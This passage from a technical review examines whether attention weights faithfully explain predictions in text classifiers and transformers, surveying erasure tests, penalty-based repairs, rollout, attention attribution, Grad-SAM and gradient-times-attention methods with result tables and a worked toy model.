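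They tested this by replacing the learned weights with equal ones, either during both training and testing or only during testing. The table gives the change in score for models with additive attention. Scores are accuracy in per cent, except for translation, which uses BLEU.

| Task | Learned weights | Equal weights throughout | Equal weights in testing only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 90.7 | −0.8 | −6.3 |
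| Business reviews (Yelp) | 66.7 | −0.5 | −6.3 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI) | 75.7 | −41.8 | −42.9 |
| Questions about news articles (CNN) | 63.4 | −30.8 | −55.9 |
| Translation of image captions (Multi30k) | 31.3 | −10.4 | −29.4 |

For SNLI and CNN, the contrast has a simple cause. In the model that Vashishth and colleagues describe, the classifier receives only a weighted average of vectors from one text, and the other text affects that average only through the attention weights. With equal weights, the classifier therefore receives no information about the second text. On SNLI, accuracy falls to 33.9 per cent, about what guessing would achieve with three classes. This shows that the model needs attention, but not that the attention weights rank the words correctly. Translation is a fairer test, because a system with equal weights still has its own previous words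 and an average of the source sentence. When trained that way, it lost a third of its BLEU score.

Removing single weights gives better evidence. On tasks with two texts and on translation, removing the largest weight changed the output substantially more than removing a random one, while on single texts the difference was small. Mohankumar and colleagues likewise found that in question answering, erasing vectors in order of attention quickly changed the answers, because the largest weights tended to fall on the answer. Yet the correlation they found between attention weights and gradients was 0.80 on IMDb but only 0.16 on bAbI 2, a set of puzzles that require two facts, and 0.19 on pairs of questions that might be paraphrases. The largest weights may fall on the answer word even when attention doesn't reliably rank the other words.

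Comparing attention to a gate also does not settle whether attention is faithful, because a nearly closed gate does keep a word's vector out of the blend, whatever the component is called. An example from Vashishth and colleagues is more useful: "This is a great movie. Too bad it is not available on home video." The largest weights fell on "great", "too" and "bad", so high weights marked words relevant to either class. The sign of α∇α could distinguish the words that support one class from those that support the other.

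Vashishth and colleagues also asked people whether the three most heavily weighted words were relevant to the prediction. With the original weights, people said yes for 84 per cent of IMDb reviews and 98.5 per cent of bAbI puzzles. With shuffled weights, the top three words were mostly irrelevant, but the model still classified 84 per cent of the reviews correctly, compared with 24 per cent of the puzzles. So a sensible heat map for a review doesn't show that the prediction depended on the weights.

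Self-attention was an exception. When Vashishth and colleagues shuffled the attention weights inside BERT, a transformer pretrained on large amounts of text, performance dropped substantially even on tasks with a single input text. Self-attention computes its weights relative to another word, so the comparison with a gate does not apply.

### Weight on uninformative words

Mohankumar and colleagues found that punctuation received 28.6 per cent of the attention in their recurrent models on Yelp and 34.0 per cent on Amazon reviews, although it made up about 11 per cent of the tokens. They treated this as a failure of plausibility and suggested that the encoder's vectors summarise the whole context. If the vector at a full stop does summarise a sentence, a large weight there may accurately reflect what the classifier used, but a reader cannot tell from it which words mattered.

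Bai, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?*, identified another reason for such weights, which they call a combinatorial shortcut. The choice of which word to highlight can itself carry information. In an extreme case, a model could highlight the first word of every positive review and the last word of every negative one. The layers after attention could then predict the class without using either word's meaning.

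To demonstrate it, they added four meaningless tokens, "A", "B", "C" and "D", to every IMDb review. The model could attend only to these tokens and the first five words, but it computed the query from the whole review. The four tokens carried no information about a review's rating, because they appeared in every review. But in a model that simply summed the weighted vectors, they received 68.3 per cent of the attention for positive reviews and 93.5 per cent for negative ones. Nearly all of the share for positive reviews went to "A", which received only 0.1 per cent of the attention in negative reviews. The model had already computed the class when it calculated the weights, and it encoded the class in which token it attended to. "A" marked positive reviews in repeated runs, probably because its pretrained vector is slightly closer to "good" than to "bad".

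Scaled attention would probably not reveal this shortcut. The vector for "A" has a large weight and provides evidence for the positive class in this classifier, so scaled attention would also rank it highly. That ranking would correctly reflect the vector's contribution but would not show which words in the review decided the class, because those words acted through the query. The experiment shows that this effect is possible, but not how common it is in ordinary classifiers, because allowing attention on only nine tokens strongly encourages the shortcut.

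Bai and colleagues tried two remedies. One trains the later layers with random attention weights, freezes them, and only then trains the attention layer, so the two cannot agree on a code. In the summing model, this reduced the share of attention on the meaningless tokens to 6.9 per cent for positive reviews and 20.6 per cent for negative ones. The other remedy multiplies each training example's loss by

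P(y) / P(y | m)

where y is the class and m is the set of attention weights. Examples whose class is easy to guess from the weights alone then count for less. This left under 7 per cent of the attention on the meaningless tokens in both classes. It did not help as consistently when a recurrent convolutional network processed the weighted vectors. There, the share fell from 85.2 to 20.8 per cent for negative reviews but rose from 17.0 to 20.5 per cent for positive ones.

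### Keeping the vectors distinct

If the similarity between vectors is the problem, training can reduce it. Mohankumar and colleagues built two versions of a recurrent encoder to do this. The orthogonal version removes from each new vector the part in the direction of the average of the earlier ones. The diversity version keeps the encoder's formula and adds a penalty to the training objective, equal to the conicity multiplied by a constant.

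The diversity penalty reduced conicity by between 71 and 93 per cent. Accuracy usually changed little (on IMDb it fell from 89.5 to 88.5 per cent), but it dropped from 63.1 to 58.2 per cent on the CNN questions. On IMDb and SST, the repaired model was about as accurate as one that processed each word separately, so a developer could get much the same result by leaving out the recurrent encoder. The repair helped more on Amazon reviews, where accuracy was 92.9 per cent with the penalty and 87.9 per cent when each word was processed separately.

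Attention in the diversity models did better on several tests. Shuffling the weights changed the output more, and erasing vectors in order of attention flipped decisions sooner. The correlation between attention and gradients rose from 0.43 to 0.77 on Amazon reviews and from 0.16 to 0.70 on bAbI 2, though it fell from 0.58 to 0.51 on SNLI. Mohankumar and colleagues also trained a separate program to find short rationales from which each model could still predict the right class. On SST, these rationales received 62 per cent of the attention, up from 35 per cent in the ordinary model. People preferred the new heat maps in 72 per cent of the Yelp reviews and 99 per cent of the simplest bAbI puzzles, but these preferences show only that the maps looked more plausible. In the erasure test, they compared attention with a random order but not with the attention gradient or the product, so they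 did not show whether attention now performed as well as the rankings that did better in 2019.

Tutek and Šnajder instead tried to keep each vector close to its own word. Their method, called tying, adds this penalty to the training objective:

(δ/n) Σᵢ ‖hᵢ − xᵢ‖²

Here xᵢ is the embedding of word i, and the constant δ sets the strength of the penalty. Another method hides some of the words and trains the encoder to predict both those words and the class. The table compares ordinary and tied models with additive attention. The probability is the average for single positions, and the loss in F1 results from shuffling the weights of a trained model.

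| Dataset | F1, ordinary | F1, tied | Probability, ordinary | Probability, tied | Loss from shuffling, ordinary | Loss from shuffling, tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.842 | 0.835 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.050 | 0.180 |
| AG News | 0.959 | 0.950 | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.039 | 0.146 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.909 | 0.914 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.141 | 0.432 |
| IMDb | 0.883 | 0.871 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.134 | 0.433 |
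| Anaemia | 0.924 | 0.913 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.224 | 0.276 |

With tying, most positions stayed close to neutral, so the prediction depended on a few vectors and their attention weights. F1 fell by about 0.01 or less.

For attention to identify words, the encoder has to preserve each word's information and also keep other words' evidence out of its vector. Tutek and Šnajder tested a simpler method that added each word's embedding directly to its encoder vector. The estimated information shared by the two roughly doubled on most datasets and was often higher than with tying. But the average probability at single positions barely changed on four of the five datasets, falling only from 0.71 to 0.69 on SST, because the vectors still contained information from other words.

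The benefit of tying may not extend to deeper encoders. On IMDb, giving a tied model equal attention weights at test time lowered F1 by 0.562 with one recurrent layer but by only 0.076 with three. Tutek and Šnajder called these results preliminary, and the pattern varied between datasets.

Tutek and Šnajder consider fragile predictions good for interpretability because fewer alternative explanations remain. Fragility does rule out cases where the weights hardly matter, but a model can depend on its weights and still give a large weight to weak evidence. The two also define a faithful attention pattern as one that favours words a human reader would judge relevant, which is closer to what Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility. Tutek and Šnajder acknowledge that their methods are not foolproof and that most of their datasets lack human-marked rationales.

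### Sparse attention

Another proposed repair gives most words a weight of exactly zero by replacing softmax, which makes every weight positive, with sparsemax. Sparsemax converts the scores into the closest set of non-negative numbers that sum to 1, and many of these are usually zero. The resulting heat map highlights fewer words, so it looks easier to interpret.

Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, found no evidence that sparse attention helps identify the important words. They used gradients to measure how strongly each input word influenced each encoder vector, and summarised the spread of that influence on a scale from 0, where one word has all of it, to 1, where all words have the same amount. For recurrent models on IMDb, the spread was 0.71 with softmax and 0.72 with sparsemax. On SST it was 0.93 and 0.91. An attention layer that selects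 three vectors may therefore still draw on most of the text.

On IMDb, attention weights agreed less with the importance of input words as Meister and colleagues made the attention sparser. They suspect that the encoder responds by spreading information across different vectors. They also conclude that sparser attention spreads importance more widely over the input, citing a negative correlation between the sparsity setting and that spread. But larger values of their setting mean sparser attention, so a negative correlation would imply the opposite. Their other results do not depend on this point. Meister and colleagues note that Treviso and Martins found sparsity helpful in 2020 with a different measure, so the evidence against it is not conclusive. However, sparsity acts only after the encoder has mixed the words and cannot undo the mixing.

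### A learned score for each word

Chrysostomou and Aletras left the encoder as it was and brought information about individual words into the blend. Their models learn a score tᵢ that depends only on which word stands at position i, not on its context. The score multiplies the attention weight:

c = Σᵢ αᵢtᵢhᵢ

They call the method task-scaling and test three ways of computing the score. The simplest, Lin-TaSc, learns one number for each word in the vocabulary, multiplies the word's embedding by it, and adds up the entries of the result. Feat-TaSc learns a separate number for every entry of every word's embedding. With 300 entries per embedding, this adds about 4 million parameters on SST, compared with about 14,000 for Lin-TaSc. Conv-TaSc scales the embedding as Lin-TaSc does, then passes it through a small convolutional network before adding up the entries.

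Chrysostomou and Aletras trained classifiers on SST, IMDb, AG News, the anaemia summaries and tweets about drug side effects. The encoders were two recurrent networks (LSTM and GRU), a convolutional network, a network that processes each word separately, and BERT with an extra attention layer on top. They tested each encoder with additive and dot-product attention on every dataset, which gave 50 combinations. They ranked the words by α, ∇α or α∇α, deleted them from the input and reran the whole model.

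The table compares the three rankings on the unmodified models when whole words are deleted. It gives the average share of words removed before the decision flipped, so lower is better.

| Models without task-scaling | α | ∇α | α∇α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive attention, all encoders | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Dot-product attention, all encoders | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| LSTM | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
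| GRU | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Convolutional encoder | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Each word separately | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| BERT | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

The gradient-based rankings therefore have an advantage for words as well as vectors. As in 2019, most of it comes from the gradient, and multiplying by the weight adds little or nothing in the LSTM and BERT models. The product helps more in choosing a single word. With additive attention, deleting the top-ranked word flipped 11.7 per cent of decisions when words were ranked by the product, 8.4 per cent when ranked by the weight and 8.2 per cent when ranked by the gradient. With BERT, the figures were 5.7, 4.8 and 5.2 per cent.

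Task-scaling considerably improved explanations based on attention multiplied by its gradient. With Lin-TaSc, the share of words that had to be removed to change the prediction fell from 0.32 to 0.17 for additive attention and from 0.41 to 0.21 for dot-product attention. On the anaemia summaries, which average about 2,200 words, changing the prediction took about 44 deletions instead of 220. By this measure, recurrent models became about as easy to explain as models that process words separately, and F1 never fell by more than 0.02.

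The attention weights themselves benefited much less. Ranked by α alone, the share for additive attention fell only from 0.44 to 0.39, and deleting the top word flipped slightly fewer decisions than before. The formula suggests why. If the output is linear and sᵢ is the evidence in vector hᵢ, the attention gradient in the new model is

∇αᵢ = tᵢsᵢ

Both gradient-based rankings therefore include the word's score, but the attention weight does not, so a heat map of the weights would leave out one of the factors in each word's contribution.

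### The comparison with input saliency methods

Chrysostomou and Aletras report that the product beat three input saliency methods in 40 of the 50 combinations. The methods were integrated gradients, gradient × input, and word omission, a form of leave-one-out. But the product came from models with Lin-TaSc and the other methods from models without it, so the comparison mixes the quality of an explanation method with a change in the model being explained.

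In their appendix, they also apply the input saliency methods to the models with Lin-TaSc. The following table shows the share of words removed for each type of attention, averaged over the 25 combinations of dataset and encoder.

| Ranking | Additive, unmodified | Additive, Lin-TaSc | Dot-product, unmodified | Dot-product, Lin-TaSc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α∇α | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
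| Gradient × input | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Word omission | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

With equal training, the product loses most of its advantage over integrated gradients. In models with Lin-TaSc, it needed a smaller share of deletions in 34 combinations, the same share in 11 and a larger share in 5, but most of the reductions were 0.02 or less. In unmodified models with dot-product attention, integrated gradients were clearly better. The product is still attractive because it needs only one gradient calculation, whereas integrated gradients need many.

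For unmodified BERT, word omission was the best of these methods, needing about 44 per cent of the words to flip a decision, compared with 52 per cent for the product and 55 per cent for integrated gradients. Word omission has to rerun the model for every word, but it shows that the gradient-based rankings missed smaller sets of words that flip the decision.

Task-scaling also reduced the number of deletions needed under integrated gradients and gradient × input. So much of the improvement comes from the model being easier to explain, or perhaps from its decisions being easier to overturn. Chrysostomou and Aletras did not include a random ranking, which would have helped separate these possibilities. Erasure tests also have other problems.

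*Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (2022) applied tying and the conicity penalty to an attention classifier and a transformer, and found that different saliency methods then agreed more with one another, with little loss in performance. Because the improvement was not specific to attention, it supports the view that such repairs do more to change the model than to show that attention explains its predictions.

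### Whether a repaired model explains the original

Each of these repairs produces a new model, and its attention weights describe only that model. If a hospital already uses an ordinary recurrent classifier, a heat map from a tied version does not explain the predictions its classifier has made, even if the two models have similar accuracy. Two classifiers that each classify 90 per cent of texts correctly can disagree on 20 per cent of them if they make their mistakes on different texts.

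Even if two models make identical predictions, they can compute them differently. Meister and colleagues suggest that the retraining in Wiegreffe and Pinter's experiments redistributed information among the encoder's vectors, and the repairs proposed by Tutek and Šnajder and by Mohankumar and colleagues work by changing where the model stores information.

The difficulty disappears if the developer deploys the repaired model instead of the original. This is realistic because the repaired model loses only a little accuracy on most classification tasks. However, the developer has to make this choice before deployment and still has to test the new model's attention.

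Some repairs train attention directly towards a desired pattern. *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention* (2019) trained the weights to match rationales marked by people, and reports that attention then also matched the model's own word attributions more closely. Training for plausibility seems to have improved faithfulness here, but it need not. Bibal and colleagues describe an experiment by Pruthi and others in which a training penalty removed attention from gendered words, although the models continued to use them. Their survey also covers Moradi and others, who penalised unfaithful attention in a translation system. They measured faithfulness by removing the largest weight, making all weights equal and shuffling them, and found that translation improved too.

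Bai and colleagues kept the original classifier and trained a separate attention-based program to select a few words from each text, then gave only those words to the classifier. On IMDb, where the program selected ten words, the classifier gave the same answer as for the full review 48.8 per cent of the time. Starting the program's training with random selections raised this to 97.1 per cent. But the program had access to the classifier's answer when it selected the words, so it could select any ten that would produce that answer. A high score shows that the selected words were enough to produce the classifier's answer, but the classifier may have based its answer for the full review on other words.

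## 2020 to 2026: multiplying attention by gradients in transformers

In the classifiers of 2019, the attention being tested was applied once, just before the output. A transformer has several attention heads in every layer. BERT-base has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and in each head every position has its own weights over all positions. A text of 128 tokens therefore produces about 2.4 million attention weights. To explain a prediction with these weights, one has to combine them into a single score per word.

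For one head, the output at position i is

oᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼvⱼ

where αᵢⱼ is the weight that position i gives to position j. The value vector vⱼ is a linear transformation of the vector at position j. The layer adds the outputs of all its heads to the vector already at position i. This addition is called a residual connection, and it lets information bypass attention altogether. A feed-forward network then transforms each position's vector separately, again with a residual connection. A classifier such as BERT reads only the final vector at a special classification token placed before the text. In the last layer, only that token's weights can affect the prediction.

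A small invented model shows how attention weights can mislead. It has two layers, each with one head and no feed-forward network. Every vector is a single number representing the evidence for "negative". The classification token and "film" start at 0, and "dreadful" starts at 1. Each layer adds an attention-weighted average of the three numbers to the number at each position.

| Attention from | To the classification token | To "dreadful" | To "film" |
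|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, classification token | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Layer 1, "dreadful" | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Layer 1, "film" | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Layer 2, classification token | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

After layer 1, the three positions hold 0.1, 1.8 and 0.6. After layer 2, the classification token holds 0.84, which is the output. All of the output came from "dreadful", but "film" has three times the weight of "dreadful" in the last layer, because layer 1 copied evidence from "dreadful" to the position of "film".

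In *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019), Brunner, Liu and colleagues measured this mixing in BERT, using gradients of each position's vector with respect to the input tokens. The original token at a position accounted for a median of 30.6 per cent of the influence on that position's vector after the first layer, and 10.7 per cent after the last. In the last two layers, another token had more influence than the original one in 30 per cent of cases. A trained linear map could still identify the original token for 93 per cent of the last layer's vectors, so being able to identify a vector's original token does not show how much that token contributed to it.

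### Interchangeable weights and short vectors

Jain and Wallace had found by search that different weights can give the same prediction. Brunner and colleagues proved that in a transformer they can give exactly the same head output. The value vectors in a BERT head have only 64 independent dimensions. If a text has at least 66 tokens, there are always changes δⱼ to the weights of a position, not all zero, for which

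Σⱼ δⱼvⱼ = 0 and Σⱼ δⱼ = 0

Adding these changes does not affect the head's output, so the model's prediction stays the same. If the changes are small enough, every weight also stays positive, as in the 2019 classifiers.

*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) objects that the proof ignores how the model generates its weights. Whether a head could produce the alternative weights depends heavily on the size of the vectors it computes its scores from. Wiegreffe and Pinter had raised a similar objection to Jain and Wallace's search.

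Brunner and colleagues proposed effective attention, which removes the part of the attention weights that cancels out. It was the forerunner of Naim and Asher's efficient attention but, unlike efficient attention, can contain negative weights. For texts of fewer than 64 tokens, nothing cancels. On longer Wikipedia passages, effective attention resembled the original weights less as length increased. BERT's middle layers give a lot of weight to the separator token, which marks the end of a passage, but effective attention did not show this peak.

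Swapping one set of interchangeable weights for another leaves the attention gradients unchanged, because the value vectors and everything after the head stay the same. The individual products α∇α change, but their sum over each position's weights does not. The ranking by gradient therefore stays the same, while the ranking by product can depend partly on which set of weights is used.

Large weights can also have little effect because they multiply short vectors. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured the length of each weighted vector, ‖αᵢⱼvⱼ‖, in BERT on 992 sequences from Wikipedia. The rank correlation between the weight and the length of the value vector was −0.69 for separator tokens, compared with −0.06 for ordinary words. Larger weights on separator tokens therefore tended to fall on shorter vectors, and these tokens contributed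 little despite their large weights.

BERT also appears to use vector length to give common words less influence. Rarer tokens had longer value vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75 with frequency rank), but frequency was barely related to the attention weights. In a German-to-English translation system, Kobayashi and colleagues got cleaner word alignments from the lengths of the weighted vectors than from the attention weights.

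Length is an incomplete correction, since a long vector may point in a direction that later layers ignore.

### The gradient of one weight

The attention gradient takes account of both length and direction. Let gᵢ be the gradient of the model's output with respect to the head's output at position i. By the same derivation as for a single attention layer,

∇αᵢⱼ = gᵢ · vⱼ = ‖gᵢ‖ ‖vⱼ‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two vectors. A short value vector gives a small gradient, and so does a vector at right angles to gᵢ. Everything that later layers do with position i is in gᵢ, including the feed-forward networks. If the model never uses what position i collects, the gradient is zero whatever the weights are.

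In the invented model, layer 2 multiplies the number at "film" by 0.6, so the gradient for the layer 1 weight from "film" to "dreadful" is 0.6. The weight is also 0.6, so the product is 0.36. The table shows all the products. The layer 1 gradients are computed with the layer 2 weights held fixed.

| Attention from | To the classification token | To "dreadful" | To "film" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, classification token | 0 | 0.12 | 0 |
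| Layer 1, "dreadful" | 0 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Layer 1, "film" | 0 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Layer 2, classification token | 0.02 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

In layer 2, "dreadful" and "film" have equal products. This is correct for the vectors at those positions, since each supplies 0.36 of the output, but wrong for the words themselves. The layer 2 products add up to 0.74, and the remaining 0.10 reaches the output through the residual connection. Even an exact account of one layer's attention therefore doesn't show where the vectors got their content or what bypassed the layer.

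### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tried to trace content back to the words using attention weights alone. Their method, attention rollout, averages the weights over the heads of each layer and mixes in the identity matrix I, which represents the residual connection:

Â = 0.5A + 0.5I

Multiplying these matrices from the last layer down to the first adds up the weights of all paths from an output position to each input word. A path's weight is the product of the weights of its steps.

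In the invented model, rollout gives 0.56 to the classification token, 0.21 to "dreadful" and 0.23 to "film". This is better than the last layer's 0.2 for "dreadful" and 0.6 for "film", but "film" still ranks above "dreadful". Rollout treats half of what each position holds after a layer as having been there before the layer, but the "film" position held nothing beforehand.

Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural. For "the key to the cabinets", the model should rely on "key". Over 2,000 sentences, they compared attention from the classification token with two measures of word importance. Blank-out replaces each word with an unknown token and records the change in the correct class's probability. The other measure uses input gradients. The table gives the mean rank correlations. Attention flow is a variant that treats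 weights as the capacities of pipes and computes the largest possible flow to each word, which takes much more computation.

| Method | Blank-out | Input gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights, first layer | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| Attention weights, last layer | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Rollout over all layers | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Flow over all layers | 0.70 | 0.61 |

Rollout did clearly better than the last layer's weights, but hardly better than those of the first layer, where positions still correspond to words. On a pretrained transformer for sentiment, the correlations with input gradients were close to zero, at 0.09 for the last layer's weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

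Rollout, like the attention weights it combines, is the same for every class and does not distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as a description of how attention passes information between positions, not of how the model's vectors change.

### Integrating the gradient

Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Attention Attribution*, multiplied attention by gradients, but averaged the gradient while scaling a layer's attention up from zero:

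Attrₕ = Aₕ ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∂F(tA)/∂Aₕ dt

Here Aₕ is the matrix of weights for head h, A contains the weights of all heads in the layer, F is the model's output, and ⊙ multiplies matrices entry by entry. At t = 0 the layer's attention passes nothing to any position, and at t = 1 the weights have their usual values. Hao and colleagues approximated the integral with 20 steps, which took about a second for 128 tokens.

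Applying integrated gradients to attention weights handles saturated outputs better than plain α∇α, which uses only the gradient at the full weights (t = 1). The scores for a layer add up to F(A) − F(0), the difference that the layer's attention makes to the output. The drawback is that the weights sum to less than 1 when t < 1, which never happened in training.

In an example that BERT classified as a contradiction, the attention weights to and from the separator token were large, but their attribution scores were low. The highest scores were for connections between "don't" in one sentence and "I know" in the other.

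In their main test, Hao and colleagues removed whole heads from BERT and measured accuracy on four classification tasks. Accuracy collapsed when they removed the two heads with the highest attribution in every layer, while removing heads by average attention had a weaker effect. They also compared their scores with an existing measure of head importance, closely related to α∇α, which multiplies a head's attention by the gradient of the training loss and takes the absolute value. Integration was competitive with this measure overall and better in one extreme case, when only a tenth of the heads were left. Accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another was then about 60 per cent with integration and about 40 per cent with the older measure. Integration may not be responsible for the difference, because Hao and colleagues also summarised each head differently, by its largest single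 score.

Another experiment is better evidence that the scores identify something the model relies on. Hao and colleagues extracted the word patterns with the highest attribution scores and inserted them into other texts. Adding one pattern lowered the model's accuracy on sentence pairs labelled as entailment from 82.87 to 0.8 per cent.

### Grad-SAM and the sign of the gradient

Barkan, Hauon and colleagues (2021), in *Grad-SAM*, returned to the single gradient and turned the products into one score per word:

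rᵢ = mean of A ⊙ max(∇A, 0)

The mean runs over all layers, all heads and all the attention that word i receives. Negative gradients count as zero, so a word scores highly only if it receives attention and more attention would raise the output.

They tested the score on BERT classifiers by using it to rank the tokens in each text. In one test, they kept the top 20 per cent of tokens (30 per cent for IMDb), masked the rest and measured F1. In the other, they masked the top 20 per cent and measured the drop in accuracy, which should be large if the score is good.

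| Ranking | F1 on top tokens, AG News | F1 on top tokens, IMDb | Drop without top tokens, SST | Drop without top tokens, AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, all layers | 0.855 | 0.837 | 0.113 | 0.118 |
| Gradient | 0.792 | 0.715 | 0.072 | 0.109 |
| Positive gradient | 0.911 | 0.946 | 0.179 | 0.132 |
| Attention × gradient | 0.778 | 0.743 | 0.152 | 0.120 |
| Attention × positive gradient (Grad-SAM) | 0.921 | 0.949 | 0.195 | 0.140 |
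| Attention from the classification token | 0.911 | 0.941 | 0.165 | 0.177 |

On the full texts, F1 was 0.942 for AG News and 0.957 for IMDb, so Grad-SAM lost very little by keeping only a fifth or a third of the tokens. Nearly all of the improvement comes from dropping negative gradients. Multiplying by the attention weight then adds 0.010 on AG News and 0.003 on IMDb. When negative gradients were kept, the product of attention and gradient did worse than attention alone at choosing which words to keep. Barkan and colleagues write that Grad-SAM outperforms the other methods in the masking test, but attention from the classification token did better on AG News. For AG News they also took gradients for the correct class instead of the predicted one, which may help a little on texts that BERT gets wrong.

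They attribute the signed product's failure to cancellation. Most of BERT's attention weights are close to zero, but many of these have negative gradients, and the resulting negative products can together outweigh the few large positive ones.

Another difficulty is that the sign of an attention gradient is partly arbitrary. As in a single attention layer, adding the same vector to all of a head's value vectors and adjusting a later constant changes neither the weights nor the predictions, but it shifts all the gradients for a position by the same amount. In a single layer, this shift could reorder the products. Here it also affects which products are counted, because that depends on their sign. The good results suggest that the constants BERT learns work well enough, but training does not guarantee this.

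Dropping negative values also hides words that count against the prediction. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) argue in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* that a faithful explanation must get both the direction and the size of a word's effect right.

Averaging over layers also counts the same evidence again each time it moves to another position. In the invented model, the products total 1.00 for "dreadful" and 0.36 for "film". These totals rank the words correctly but add up to more than the output, which is only 0.84.

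### Multiplying through the layers

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, combined gradients with the path-tracing of rollout. They used a relevance score for each attention weight instead of the weight itself, and computed these scores by layer-wise relevance propagation. This method passes the output backwards, and each unit divides what it receives among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. The total should stay the same from layer to layer.

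Residual connections make this unstable. If a connection adds 1,000 and −999 to get 1, the two inputs receive relevances of 1,000 and −999. Attention causes a different problem, because it multiplies two computed quantities, the weights and the value vectors, and the usual rule then does not preserve the total. Chefer and colleagues rescale the scores at both points. For each layer they then compute

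Ā = I + meanₕ (∇A ⊙ R)⁺

where R holds the relevances of the attention weights, the plus sign sets negative entries to zero, and the mean runs over heads. Multiplying these matrices through the layers gives a score for each input.

A year later they simplified the method. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, replaced the relevance with the attention weight itself:

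Ā = meanₕ (∇A ⊙ A)⁺

They start with the identity matrix, R = I, and update it at every layer from the first to the last:

R ← R + Ā · R

R now denotes the accumulated scores. In the invented model, after layer 1, the row for the classification token is (1, 0.12, 0), the row for "dreadful" is (0, 1.16, 0), and the row for "film" is (0, 0.36, 1). Layer 2 adds these rows, multiplied by the layer 2 products 0.02, 0.36 and 0.36, to the row for the classification token:

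"dreadful": 0.12 + 0.02 × 0.12 + 0.36 × 1.16 + 0.36 × 0.36 ≈ 0.67

"film": 0 + 0.02 × 0 + 0.36 × 0 + 0.36 × 1 = 0.36

"Dreadful" now ranks clearly first, because the update passes part of the credit for the vector at "film" back to it. But "film" still gets 0.36 in credit that it shouldn't, because the 1 in its row would be right only if that position still held its own word.

The main test used 50,000 ImageNet images and a vision transformer, which treats square patches of an image as tokens. Chefer and colleagues masked pixels in order of their scores and measured the area under the accuracy curve. The area should be small when the highest-ranked pixels are masked first and large when the lowest-ranked are. The table includes three reduced versions of the 2020 method and the result for its 2021 successor.

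| Method | Highest-ranked first | Lowest-ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, last layer | 23.99 | 45.55 |
| Rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 |
| Relevance, last layer | 19.64 | 50.49 |
| Gradient × relevance, all layers (2020) | 17.03 | 54.16 |
| Attention in place of the gradient | 18.23 | 52.88 |
| Last layer only | 18.01 | 52.43 |
| Second layer only | 27.33 | 37.42 |
| Gradient × attention, all layers (2021) | 17.32 | 54.61 |

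Multiplying attention by its gradient in the last layer alone does better than rollout over all layers when the highest-ranked pixels are removed first. Adding the other layers improves the result by about one point, so most of the benefit comes from the last layer. This may not hold for models that mix their tokens more thoroughly. A layer near the input does badly by itself because its weights precede most of the computation.

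Replacing relevance with attention weights made almost no difference, so Chefer and colleagues concluded that relevance propagation was unnecessary. The 2021 method needs only the attention weights and their gradients, which standard software provides, whereas relevance propagation requires special code for every type of layer.

The 2021 method also covers models in which one sequence attends to another, such as the words of a question and the regions of an image. One such model remained largely accurate even after more than 80 per cent of the image regions were removed, lowest-ranked first. Chefer and colleagues also turned the scores of an object detector into outlines of the objects it had found. Average precision was 13.1 with the new method, 7.2 with an adaptation of the 2020 method, 5.6 with the last layer's attention and 0.1 with rollout. They counted an outline as correct at a much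 smaller overlap than usual and left out small objects. At a stricter threshold, their method was only two or three times better than chance, and the other methods barely beat chance.

### What the multiplication leaves out

The update has no exact interpretation like the one α∇α has in a single layer. The gradient of a layer 1 weight already includes the effect of layer 2, and the update then multiplies by the layer 2 products again. The scores therefore depend on the scale of the output. If we multiply the output by 10, every product grows tenfold, but terms that pass through two layers grow a hundredfold. In the invented model, this changes the scores to 23.8 for "dreadful" and 3.6 for "film", which raises their ratio from 1.9 to 6.6.

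With different numbers, two words could swap ranks if one affects the classification token directly and the other affects it through an intermediate position. In a two-class model, explaining the probability instead of the raw score multiplies every gradient by the same factor. This alone could change the ranking in a model with several layers, but not in a single layer. Chefer and colleagues noticed that the products of attention and gradient tend to be small compared with the identity matrix. They rescale these products for attention between sequences, but not in the update for self-attention.

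The multiplied matrices also omit the feed-forward networks, which influence the scores in the 2021 method only through the gradients. A feed-forward network works on one position at a time and can't move information between words, so omitting it does not in itself assign credit to the wrong position. But it can amplify or erase what a vector carries, and the identity matrix doesn't reflect this because it gives the old content the same share in every layer. Early versions of relevance propagation for transformers had a similar gap. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), they applied their rules only inside the attention blocks. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) stopped the propagation before it reached the input because its purpose was to find important heads.

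### Relevance through the weights or through the values

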